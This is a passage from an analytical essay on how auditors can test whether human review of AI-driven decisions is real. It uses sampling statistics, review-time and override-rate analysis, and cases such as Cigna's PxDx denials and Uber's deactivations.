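"None" means that the clean sample does not rule out, at 95% confidence, that every review in the office is perfunctory. With 60 records, this happens whenever s is below about 4.9%.

An auditor cannot determine s from the log, because that would require knowing which reviews were perfunctory. Flags in the log do set a minimum for s, which a clean log does not. For example, if f is zero and the check flags 5% of records, s must be at least 5%, because every flagged record is a perfunctory review.

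To estimate s, the auditor needs some reviews already known to be perfunctory, which can be found by planting errors. Suppose the office finds 30 of them and the check flags three. The best estimate of s is 10%, but with so few cases the true value could plausibly be as low as 2.8%, the lower 95% confidence bound. If s is 2.8%, the bound on π from 500 clean records is about 21% instead of 6%. Because both inputs are now uncertain, the combined confidence is at least 90%, not 95%. Finding more known perfunctory reviews may then help the auditor more than drawing more records.

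Even a good estimate of s can go out of date, because s is an average over different ways of skipping the work. Suppose one perfunctory review in ten used to stand out because the reviewer approved the claim after the letter had gone. The office then changes its software so that no letter can be sent without approval. Late approvals disappear from the log, so for a check on timing s falls from 10% to zero, and the auditor can learn less from the log than before. The same happens when a form can't be saved without a staff number. A clean sample then confirms that the software enforces its rules, which is useful, but it contains no information about the reviewers' attention.

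### Whether log audits deter skipped reviews

A defender of log audits can reply that the audits change behaviour as well as measure it. Reviewers who know that someone checks the records will not skip reviews, and an office that stops reviewing altogether will be caught.

The auditor can see gross failures, such as a missing, unauthorised or late approval, directly, so for those failures s is close to 100% and the ordinary bounds apply. Bad results are also easier to interpret than good ones. If 12 of 60 records contain no approval, the auditor can report, without estimating s, that the office cannot show a review for a substantial share of its decisions.

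There is less evidence that log audits make people read more carefully. Many of the accounting staff who spoke to Fogarty and colleagues believed the Sarbanes-Oxley rules had made managers pay closer attention to controls and clarified who was accountable for what. But these are the impressions of people who run the controls, and the rules go well beyond checking for signatures. Under them, outside auditors also question managers about how they reached their conclusions.

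A reviewer in the claims office who worries only about the log can press "approve" before the letter goes out, which takes a second, instead of examining the claim, which takes most of nine minutes. Suppose again that 20,000 of the month's reviews are perfunctory and that 2,000 of those stand out because the approvals were late. The office announces an audit of the log, and late approvals stop, so the flag rate drops to zero whether or not reviewers read more carefully. The perfunctory share falls from 50% to 45% if all 2,000 became careful reviews, but stays at 50% if reviewers only clicked sooner. Some reviewers may also start reading claims that the check could never have flagged, especially if they are unsure what the auditor looks for.

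Audit regulation offers a recent example of this ambiguity. The US regulator inspects a selection of each large accounting firm's audits. According to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, inspectors found deficiencies in 21% of the Deloitte audits they reviewed in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that the four largest firms' 2025 improvement was due to chance at 1 in 14,000.

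Sampling risk is therefore a poor explanation for the fall. But the CLS Blue Sky Blog article leaves open whether the firms' audits improved or the regulator changed its inspection methods or general stance. In the model's terms, q fell, and either a lower π or a lower s could be responsible. The same two explanations are possible when an office reports fewer flagged records after a year of log audits.

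Log audits probably deter empty review more when reviewers cannot predict them. Under the 2004 standard in the Federal Register, auditors were supposed to vary the nature, timing and extent of their tests from year to year. If the claims office's auditor always runs the same three checks, reviewers only have to satisfy those three. If the auditor sometimes reopens a claim and compares it with the policy, reviewers have a reason to read the claims.

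The staff number in each record can also deter carelessness without any audit, because a manager can use it to trace a bad decision to the person who approved it. That only works if someone notices the error. The owner of the damaged roof has good reason to complain about a wrong refusal, but a claimant who was overpaid will usually keep quiet.

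## What review times, override rates and written reasons reveal

Many systems log more than an approval and a staff number. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that checking a claim of human oversight means looking at how long reviews took, how often reviewers rejected or corrected the AI's outputs, and what reasons they gave. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) asks for similar figures and the quality of a sample of reviews. An auditor can treat each detail like a late approval, asking how often perfunctory and substantive reviews would each fail the check. These details are mostly more useful for detecting bad reviews than for confirming good ones.

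### How short is too short

Suppose the file on the damaged roof is 1,500 words long. Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. The average reader would need 6 minutes 18 seconds to read the file, and someone reading 300 words a minute would need 5 minutes.

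To avoid wrongly accusing a fast reader, an auditor should use the fastest confirmed speed for reading with comprehension as the limit. Education Progress puts it at no more than 800 words a minute, in a laboratory where the words appeared one after another at the same spot so that readers did not have to move their eyes. At that speed, 1,500 words take 1 minute 53 seconds, so a reviewer who spent 40 seconds on the file did not read all of it. One who spent three minutes probably didn't either, but may have skimmed it. An older estimate cited by Brysbaert puts skimming at 450 words a minute.

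The auditor should count only the words specific to the claim, because someone who handles 12,000 claims a year has no need to reread the standard policy wording. The review time should include every session spent on the claim, so if the reviewer read the file on Monday and approved the refusal on Tuesday, both sessions count.

An auditor can also use reading speeds to check the whole office without timestamps. An average reader gets through about 2,250 words in the nine and a half minutes available per claim. If the files averaged 3,000 words, each reviewer would need 210 hours to read the month's 1,000 files at average speed, or 167 hours at 300 words a minute. Both exceed the 157.5 hours in the working month, so the office could not credibly claim that its reviewers read every file in full.

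However, a substantive review doesn't always require a full reading. To catch the AI's mistake in the roof claim, a reviewer has to find one date in the policy, which might take 20 seconds. Another reviewer could spend six minutes on the file without looking at that date.

A log of which documents the reviewer opened can therefore be more useful than a log of minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment on reviews of drafted briefs, some of which contained a wrong figure. Reviewers corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. In all 16 reviews that let a wrong figure through, they had never looked at such a line. Lookups also depended on what reviewers believed about the drafter, which erred 30% of the time. Reviewers who were told the rate was 3% looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, while those told the truth looked up at least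 one line in every review. The experiment was small, and claims staff may behave differently, but the mechanism is the same as in the roof claim.

If the log shows that a reviewer approved the refusal without opening the policy, the auditor knows that the reviewer did not check the start date against it. If the log shows that the reviewer opened the policy, the auditor can be less sure that they checked the date, because they may have looked at the wrong page or for the wrong thing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw an AI coding agent. The participants were confident in their work but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault.

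### Why long times prove little

Health researchers have a lot of experience estimating working time from logs, because electronic health record systems track what clinicians view and edit. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies that used such logs. The basic difficulty is that a three-minute gap between clicks may mean that a clinician was reading a note or had walked away.

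Software companies and researchers use widely different rules for handling the gaps. Epic, a large supplier of these systems, counts only periods in which clicks or keystrokes come less than five seconds apart, so someone who reads a page for 75 seconds without touching the keyboard or mouse adds nothing to the total. Some researchers allow gaps of up to five minutes, which would count a four-minute coffee break as work.

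Only eight of the 102 studies reported validating their measures, and one of those eight compared logged time with screen recordings. Seventeen of the 102 warned that such measures may underestimate use, for example by missing what people read without clicking, and six warned that they may overestimate it.

Logs can still accurately record when someone starts and stops. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared logged times with observers' times for 101 clinic visits. The average gap for each step appears to have been a minute or less. Individual gaps varied more, with standard deviations of 1.5 for physicians' log-ins and 1.9 for their log-offs. If a claims log were no more precise, an auditor could trust a reviewer's average over hundreds of claims much more than the duration of a single nine-minute review. The observers checked when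 people logged in and out, which is easier to verify than whether they were paying attention.

Reviewers can easily satisfy activity rules without working. Under one of the rules used by Cerner, another supplier, a minute counts as active if the mouse moves more than 1,700 pixels. That is less than the width of an ordinary 1,920-pixel screen, so a reviewer could meet the rule by moving the mouse now and then, or by using a device that moves it for them.

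Leaving windows open is even easier. If the claims office announces that it will flag every review shorter than two minutes, a reviewer can open ten claims in ten tabs, wait, and approve them all without being flagged. An auditor can catch this by looking for overlapping reviews. If one person's reviews add up to 14 hours in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, many of the windows were open at the same time. But a reviewer who opens claims one at a time and looks at their phone will leave the same review times as a careful colleague.

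### What an override rate leaves open

The override rate depends on the quality of both the AI and the reviewers. An office therefore can't show that its AI is accurate by citing a low rate, or that its reviewers are alert by citing a high one.

Let e be the AI error rate, c the catch rate, and g the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override. A share e of all outputs is wrong, and reviewers override a fraction c of those. The remaining 1 − e are correct, and reviewers override a fraction g of those. The override rate, o, is the sum:

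o = e·c + (1 − e)·g

Two very different offices with 40,000 claims a month can have nearly the same override rate:

| | Accurate AI, careful reviewers | Poor AI, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (e) | 3% | 15% |
| Catch rate (c) | 90% | 14% |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden (g) | 0.3% | 1% |
| Override rate (o) | 2.99% | 2.95% |
| Overrides a month | 1,196 | 1,180 |
| Wrong outputs approved a month | 120 | 5,160 |

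The second office approves 43 times as many wrong outputs as the first, but its monthly total of overrides is only 16 lower, which is well within chance variation.

Rechecking the overrides would help a little. In the first office, about 90% of them correct a real error, compared with 71% in the second. But this only shows how many errors the reviewers caught (e·c), not how many there were.

The override rate is much more useful when the auditor has a separate estimate of the AI error rate, for example from the accuracy sample that the ICO asks for in its audit toolkit. Each caught error requires an override, so the catch rate is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If the AI is wrong on 15% of claims and reviewers override 3%, they catch at most 20% of the errors and approve at least 4,800 wrong outputs a month, even if every override is right.

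The same formula cannot show that reviewers are good. If the AI is wrong on 3% of claims and reviewers override 3%, the upper limit on the catch rate is 100%. The true rate could be as low as zero, because reviewers might have overridden only correct outputs.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes comparing override rates with measured error rates in this way, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. The argument is sound over enough cases. A careful reviewer in the first office would have no overrides on about 23% of days, but would almost never go a month without one. But if the AI erred on only one claim in 1,000, a reviewer who caught 90% of errors and never overrode a correct output would have a 41% chance of a month with no overrides.

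High rates need the same caution. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, and recommends combining such figures with qualitative reviews of cases. A reviewer who learns that managers expect an override rate of about 3% could override every 33rd claim without reading any. If the choice is unrelated to whether the AI is right, c, g and o are all 3%, whatever the AI error rate.

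### Published rates from Poland and Spain

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring formula to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks had the final say but corrected fewer than 4% of the results. Some of this was probably rubber-stamping, but *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the German research institute HIIG, reports that clerks used the results in different ways. Many treated the computer as the decision-maker. Others used its result as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the category to suit the unemployed person's expectations.

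Clerks also entered many of the answers the software used to calculate the score, and sometimes chose them to influence the result. A clerk who disagreed with the likely category could therefore change it without an override, and the record would show agreement. The error rate is also unknown, and may not be well defined, because the ministry had calibrated the formula to place preset shares of people in each category, so there was no obvious standard for a correct result.

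Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a domestic violence victim will be attacked again. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that officers can raise the score by hand, but cites a 2014 study in which they kept the automatic outcome in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same percentage and concludes that the decision is being left to an algorithm.

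That conclusion may be right, but the 95% does not establish it, because we would also need to know how many scores were wrong. If 5% of the scores were too low, officers who raised 5% could have caught every one of them, but if 25% were too low, they caught at most a fifth. The rate is also from 2014 and should not be quoted as a description of how officers use the system now, because The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported in January 2025 that the government had announced a major overhaul.

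### Reasons for disagreeing and reasons for agreeing

Some systems prompt reviewers for a written reason only when they disagree with the recommendation. The UK Home Office uses Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action staff should consider next. According to the campaign group Privacy International, officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. In an August 2025 complaint reported by Computer Weekly, the group argued that such "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

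In an account reproduced by the ICO, the Home Office said that IPIC only provides recommendations, which staff can accept or reject, and that there are no targets for either. The absence of targets is relevant, but rejecting a recommendation still takes more effort than accepting it. In the claims office, if an explanation takes three minutes to write, overriding the AI uses about a third of the time available for the claim, so a reviewer who is behind on the day's 48 claims has a reason to agree with it.

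The rule also leaves approvals unexplained, although they include every error that reviewers miss. When reviewers must give reasons for approvals too, they often write text that would fit any claim, such as "policy terms checked, refusal appropriate". A database query can find repeated wording, but 400 identical reasons from one reviewer show only that the reviewer used a template, which careful people also do to save time. The auditor learns more from a reason that contains a fact found in the file but not in the AI's summary. "The policy schedule gives a start date of 1 March" is hard to write unless a person or software has opened the policy.

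A written reason can also be strong evidence that a review was inadequate. Suppose the reviewer of the roof claim wrote, "The loss on 3 March came before cover began on 10 March." Comparing that sentence with the policy would show that the reviewer repeated the AI's error and did not check the date properly. If the AI had been right about the date, the same sentence would not show whether the reviewer had checked it.

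Some reasons are true and specific but describe a check that someone else made. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about overseeing AI agents that write software, and found that one shortcut was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. "All tests pass" may be accurate, but Ghanem points out that tests written by the same process as the code inherit its assumptions about what the code should do. In the claims office, the equivalent reason is "dates agree with the summary".

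AI can now write the reasons as well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 proposed code changes at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its developers' output with AI. Review bots wrote about half of the comments on those changes. The researchers identified bots partly by their account names and partly by behaviour such as repetitive text. That works when a bot has its own account, but it would not reliably identify a comment that a person generated with a chatbot and posted under their own name.

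This weakens the claims auditor's test of case-specific facts. An AI tool with access to the file can look up the start date and include it in a fluent explanation, so the detail no longer shows that a person looked at the policy. It may show that a second AI tool did, which has some value but is different from human review.

He and colleagues also found that automated review came to cover more code changes than human review, and that the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the code needed fewer comments, or the bots caught what people used to catch. More faults may also have got through without anyone noticing them yet, since people only reverse a change when they discover something wrong with it.

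Written entries can be more informative if reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, as Ghanem recommends. In the claims office, the screen could hide the AI's summary until the reviewer had entered the policy's start date and a provisional outcome. The reviewer could not then copy the wrong date from the summary, and the log would contain a judgement to compare with the AI's. This would take more time per claim, and a reviewer could still ask another AI tool for the answer.

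### Patterns across one reviewer's records

An auditor can learn little from a single four-minute approval, but 1,000 reviews by the same person can show whether their behaviour changes with the claims. Someone who reads at 238 words a minute needs about four more minutes for each extra 1,000 words. If a reviewer spends four minutes on both 500-word and 5,000-word files, they are not reading the long ones in full, because that would require 1,250 words a minute. If review times rise with file length, the reviewer may be reading, although someone who knows about the check could imitate the pattern.

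Auditors can also learn from how override rates change with workload. According to audit text in the AI Incident Database, Spanish officers raised the VioGén score in 5% of cases, and less often when they felt overworked. An officer's workload does not make the scores more accurate, so if the cases on busy and quiet days were otherwise similar, officers on busy days were probably accepting scores they would have raised with more time.

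The claims office can make such comparisons fairer by assigning claims to reviewers at random. All 40 reviewers then face about the same AI error rate, so large differences in their override rates come from the reviewers. Suppose an auditor rechecks one reviewer's overrides and finds that 27 of their 1,000 claims contained a real AI error. Apart from chance variation, the AI error rate is then at least 2.7% for every reviewer, so a colleague who overrode only two of 1,000 claims caught at most about 7% of the errors in them.

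Overrides should also be more frequent on the kinds of claims the AI often gets wrong. Suppose tests show that it errs on 1% of simple claims and 10% of storm claims on new policies. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors and wrongly overrides 0.3% of correct outputs will override 1.2% of the simple claims and 9.3% of the storm claims. A reviewer who overrides at random 3% of the time will override about 3% of each kind. In a month with 200 of these storm claims, the first reviewer would override about 19 and the second about six.

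An auditor might even try to calculate the catch rate from this difference. If c and g are the same for both kinds of claim, the equation for the override rate gives

c − g = (o₂ − o₁) / (e₂ − e₁)

where 1 stands for the simple claims and 2 for the difficult ones. For the careful reviewer, the result is 89.7%, which is correct.

But the assumption is doubtful, because claims that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. If the reviewer catches 90% of errors on simple claims and only 50% on hard ones, the override rates are 1.2% and 5.3%. The calculation then gives a catch rate of 46%, lower than the true rate on either kind of claim.

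## Investigations that compared records with conduct

Reviewers and their employers produce the approvals, times and reasons in a review log, so an auditor who reads only the log relies on information from the people under audit. Regulators, journalists and courts have sometimes had other evidence of what reviewers did, such as internal spreadsheets, accounts from former staff or data from a separate system. In several cases, that evidence did not match the records.

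### Recruiters who read some applications and glanced at others

In March 2026, the ICO reported on employers that use automated recruitment tools. Many of these tools score how well candidates suit a job by analysing their written answers or skills tests. According to *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the report, most employers thought the tools only supported decisions made by people. These employers required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. But the ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that the tools were making decisions without meaningful human involvement.

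In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A green candidate in the same process may get a genuine review.

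Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and the tool marks 100 green, 300 amber and 600 red. The manager reads every green application and half of the amber ones. The log contains 1,000 decisions by a trained manager, but at most 250 of them followed a substantive review. An auditor who stratified the sample by colour would not discover this, because the records of the red rejections are as complete as the others.

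Suppose the tool wrongly marks 20 unsuitable people green and 20 suitable people red. If the manager spots 18 of the unsuitable people and none of the suitable ones, the catch rate is 45%. That average hides the fact that the manager corrected none of the wrong red marks. The 18 overrides may even reassure the employer, which will never meet the 20 good candidates it lost. The same thing would happen in the claims office if reviewers read files carefully before paying a large sum but clicked through the refusals.

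The ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates, but this is only indirect evidence that they skipped those applications. Employers also could not consistently demonstrate how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores, though some of those managers may have been more careful than their employers could show. The chapter says "most employers" without giving a number, so auditors cannot take a rate from it to apply elsewhere.

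### Denials too numerous to read

Cigna, a large US health insurer, has used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The system checks whether a test or treatment matches the patient's diagnosis on a list of approved pairs. If the two don't match, a doctor who works as a Cigna medical director signs off on the denial. The patient gets a letter, signed by a doctor, saying that the test or treatment was not medically necessary.

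In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal Cigna documents about these sign-offs. The documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. The figure has since appeared in a lawsuit, a court order and the trade press, but these all trace back to the same news report, so they do not confirm it independently.

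The volume of denials provides a check that does not depend on the average. Cigna gave its medical directors monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had cleared, and one director had rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. A doctor who did nothing else for eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays in those months would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Working 12 hours a day, seven days a week, would have raised that to 21 seconds. The calculation assumes that the scorecard figures were total denials, as former Cigna doctors told ProPublica. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

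Former staff described the work similarly. One doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or a fifth of a second per claim. That is six times faster than the average in the documents, so at least one of the two figures does not describe typical practice. A doctor working at either speed would not have time to open a patient's file. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx denials. His account is hard to dismiss as a grievance because he was defending the system as efficient, though he may have known more about its design than about how each doctor used it in 2022.

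ProPublica also found that in 2014, when Cigna was considering adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, officials estimated that the company would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test. Officials may have allowed for some disagreement by doctors, but a company that can predict denials this precisely probably does not expect its reviewers to change many outcomes.

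Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect that doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, the company said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and is not powered by AI or an algorithm. It added that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care. PxDx may well be a simple matching list, but an auditor faces the same problem as with AI, because a person is signing off on an outcome proposed by a machine.

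Cigna gave a fuller account of the doctors' work in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in the lawsuit. The company said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approved the denial if they agreed.

A doctor might be able to compare two codes with a familiar policy in a few seconds. As with the policy date in the roof claim, a short check can be enough if it is the right one. But the computer has already compared the codes, so a doctor who repeats the comparison will mostly catch mistakes the computer made in comparing them. If the denial is wrong because of something in the patient's history, the doctor has to open the file to find the error.

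The central case in ProPublica's report shows the difference. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Cigna paid after an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. This is only one case, and it came to light because the patient, himself a doctor, kept appealing. Cigna had estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so an auditor who counted successful appeals would learn little about wrong denials among the other 95%.

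### What courts made of the sign-offs

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that doctors signed off on denials in batches without opening patients' files, although Cigna had promised in its policies that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied the central allegations.

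In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's argument that it had kept its promise because doctors were the ones using the system (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The judge held that the policy wording does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", so a signature alone would not satisfy that wording.

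At that stage the judge had to accept the patients' allegations as true and ask whether they would amount to a breach, so the ruling did not establish that Cigna's doctors had only pushed the button. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explained that such a ruling does not decide the merits. The judge let some of the patients proceed with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, but dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms entitling them to payment.

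The judge did look at evidence on one factual question, Cigna's claim that three of the six patients had never had a PxDx review. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that there were no such letters for those three. The patients argued that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence for this, so the judge accepted Cigna's account, which relied on the company's own records.

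The case has not yet gone to trial. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning witnesses under oath, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). An April *Minute Order* (2026) had given the patients until 15 October to ask to represent a wider class, and in August the two sides proposed moving that date to 29 October. The August filing lists a trial date of 30 November 2027. Until a court weighs the evidence, the claim that doctors did not examine the denials remains an allegation, though considerable documentary evidence supports it.

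The Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber's defence was that software flagged possible fraud and two members of its risk team then considered each case under internal protocols, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of an earlier ruling by a lower court, adds that both employees had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver.

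On paper, that is more human involvement than in the claims office, where one reviewer decides alone. But the appeal court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence and found that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a summary by an EU agency. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the drivers learned of the deactivation from a notice, without personal contact. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had checked the cases by hand, but did not show that those checks were more than token.

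The court wanted evidence that the employees had really influenced the outcome, and a description of the procedure did not provide it. Uber would have had a better case with notes of what each employee examined and why they believed the driver had committed fraud, or with examples of employees stopping a deactivation.

Having two employees' names in a record can also add less protection than it seems to. Suppose each employee would recognise half of all false accusations, and either one can block a deactivation. If they judge independently, they would protect 75% of wrongly accused drivers. If the second simply follows the first, they would protect only 50%, and the record would look the same.

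*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that a Dutch court later found Uber had not given two drivers the information about their dismissals that the appeal court had ordered. Its publisher, ADCU, is a drivers' union that brought the case with a campaign group.

In California, the three patients had no evidence to contradict Cigna's records, so they lost on that point. In Amsterdam, however, Uber could not support its claim that people had reviewed the deactivations, and the drivers won. An organisation that plans to rely on human review should therefore ask what evidence it could produce if a court expected it to prove that the review was real.

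### Checking a log against data the reviewer does not control

Uber's drivers and Cigna's patients needed years of litigation to obtain evidence from inside the companies. In some workplaces, an auditor can instead compare the log with evidence already held in a second system.

Staff at nuclear plants walk through the plant at set times, check equipment and sign a log. *Falsification of Plant Records*, a 1992 information notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warned plants about staff who had signed for rounds they had not made. Investigators had compared the logs with data from doors that recorded who entered. If a worker signed for a check in a room at 2 a.m. but the door data had no record of them there, the entry was probably false.

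The comparison works because the person who signs the log does not write the door data. If the door data show no entry for a logged check, that is strong evidence that the check did not happen, unless the worker followed a colleague through an open door. An entry at the right time is weaker evidence that the check did happen, because it shows only that someone used the worker's card to go in, and that person may have left without looking at a gauge.

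Direct observation can show whether people carried out the steps that were recorded. Surgical teams complete part of a safety checklist before the first incision, with items such as confirming the patient's name and the procedure. In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012) compared hospital records with what observers saw during 142 operations on children. The records showed 100% compliance with this part of the checklist. The observers saw no operation in which the team completed all 13 items, and the average was four.

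If those 142 operations were a random sample, an auditor could apply the formula for clean samples to the records and correctly say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.1% of operations lacked a completed checklist on file. The auditor could also apply it to the observations, which, unlike the records, show what happened to the patients, and correctly say with the same confidence that teams fully carried out the checklist in fewer than 2.1% of operations.

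Observers may miss a check that a nurse makes quietly or before the observer arrives, which would make the teams look worse than they were. But people tend to take more care when watched, so unobserved teams may have skipped even more checks. Neither effect seems large enough to explain a gap between every operation in the records and none in the observations.

The claims office could make a similar comparison without watching reviewers work. Suppose it keeps policies in a separate document store, which logs each time an account opens a file. The auditor draws a random sample of 300 of March's 40,000 review records and checks the log to see whether the reviewer opened the policy before the decision. In 90 cases, or 30%, the log has no record of this. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 25% to 35%, or about 10,000 to 14,000 of the month's claims.

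The auditor should not accuse anyone yet. A reviewer may have read a printed copy or used a preview that the store does not log, or the two systems' clocks may disagree. To test the store, the auditor could open 20 policies in the ways reviewers normally do and see whether each one appears. If all 20 do, the store could still be missing up to 14% of openings, at 95% confidence. Taking that worst case and the 30% estimate, the correction for imperfect checks from the earlier discussion of clean samples gives

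(0.30 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) ≈ 0.19

So reviewers would still have made about 19% of their decisions without the policy open. Those reviews were perfunctory for claims that depend on a date or a term in the policy.

This works only if the store is separate from the review software. If the software opens the policy automatically whenever someone loads a claim, the store will log an opening for every case and the auditor will learn nothing from the comparison. Reviewers may also start opening every policy, whether or not they read it, once they hear about the check, so the auditor learns most by applying it to months before they knew about it.

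### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

The Cigna and Uber cases began because someone was unhappy with a decision or willing to talk about how the company made it. They show that a signed record can be badly misleading, or at least that a company may be unable to prove that it isn't. They cannot be used to estimate what share of organisations have the same problem.

Suppose outsiders investigate 20 of 1,000 claims offices after complaints and find empty review in ten. If complaints arise at random, the best estimate is that half of all offices have the problem. But suppose only 50 of the 1,000 do, and the investigators visited ten of those and ten of the 950 good offices. They would report the same result, although the true rate was 5%. To tell these situations apart, they would need to know how much more likely a bad office is to attract a complaint than a good one.

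The bias can also make superficial review seem rarer than it is. ProPublica could calculate how fast doctors worked partly because Cigna tracked it on monthly scorecards. An office that keeps no such figures, and whose former staff stay silent, may review cases just as superficially and never attract attention. A low number of scandals is therefore weak evidence that review usually works.

The surgical study avoids part of this problem because its observers watched ordinary operations, not ones that had already gone wrong. It gives a meaningful rate for the operations it covered, though other hospitals may do better. The document-store check has the same advantage if the auditor chooses the claims at random. The auditor can then estimate how many reviewers never opened the policy, but still won't know whether those who did open it reached the right answer.

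## Having a second person judge the same cases again

A log of opened policies can show that a reviewer never looked at a start date, but someone has to read the claim to tell whether the decision was right. In a re-review, a second person judges a case that a reviewer has already decided, and the auditor compares the two judgements. The auditor can then count the errors that reviewers missed, although turning that count into a catch rate takes some care.

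### Designing the re-review

The auditor needs a random sample of approvals to find errors that reviewers approved. The auditor also needs a random sample of overrides to estimate how often reviewers were right to disagree with the AI, and to find cases in which a reviewer replaced a correct output with a wrong one.

The second judge should have the documents a careful reviewer would use, such as the policy and the builder's estimate, but not the AI's recommendation, its summary or the first reviewer's decision. Otherwise the judge could repeat the reviewer's mistake about the roof policy's start date.

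Hiding what happened later from the second judge matters too. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites a 1993 study of mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Readers who did not know about the diagnosis found signs of cancer in 41% of cases, compared with 75% for readers who did. A claims judge who knows that a customer has appealed will probably look harder for a mistake.

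An auditor can keep the second reviewer from knowing which cases are suspect by mixing them with ordinary ones. In a Polish audit of cervical smears, described in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, three experts reread 374 smears that laboratories had possibly misread, mixed with 866 others that the auditors had added to disguise them.

The auditor also has to decide in advance what counts as an error. *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, a review by the US public health agency CDC, lists a laboratory where rereaders found errors in 0.4% of negative smears if they counted only definite lesions, and in 2.4% if they also counted unusual cells of uncertain meaning. In the claims office, the result could depend just as heavily on whether a £20 underpayment counts as an error.

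When the second judge disagrees with the original decision, a third person should decide the case without knowing who reached which conclusion. If 0.3% of approvals were wrong, and the second judge objected to all of those and to 1% of the correct ones, about three-quarters of the objections would be false alarms.

The auditor should have two judges read some of the same cases independently and measure how often they agree. Simple agreement is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose each judge marks 30 of 1,000 claims as wrong, but only ten claims are on both lists. They agree on 96% of claims, mostly because they both accept the easy ones. Statisticians therefore use kappa, which corrects for chance:

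κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two judges who each marked 3% of claims at random would agree 94.2% of the time, so pₑ is 0.942 and κ is only about 0.31, where 1 means perfect agreement.

### From errors found to a catch rate

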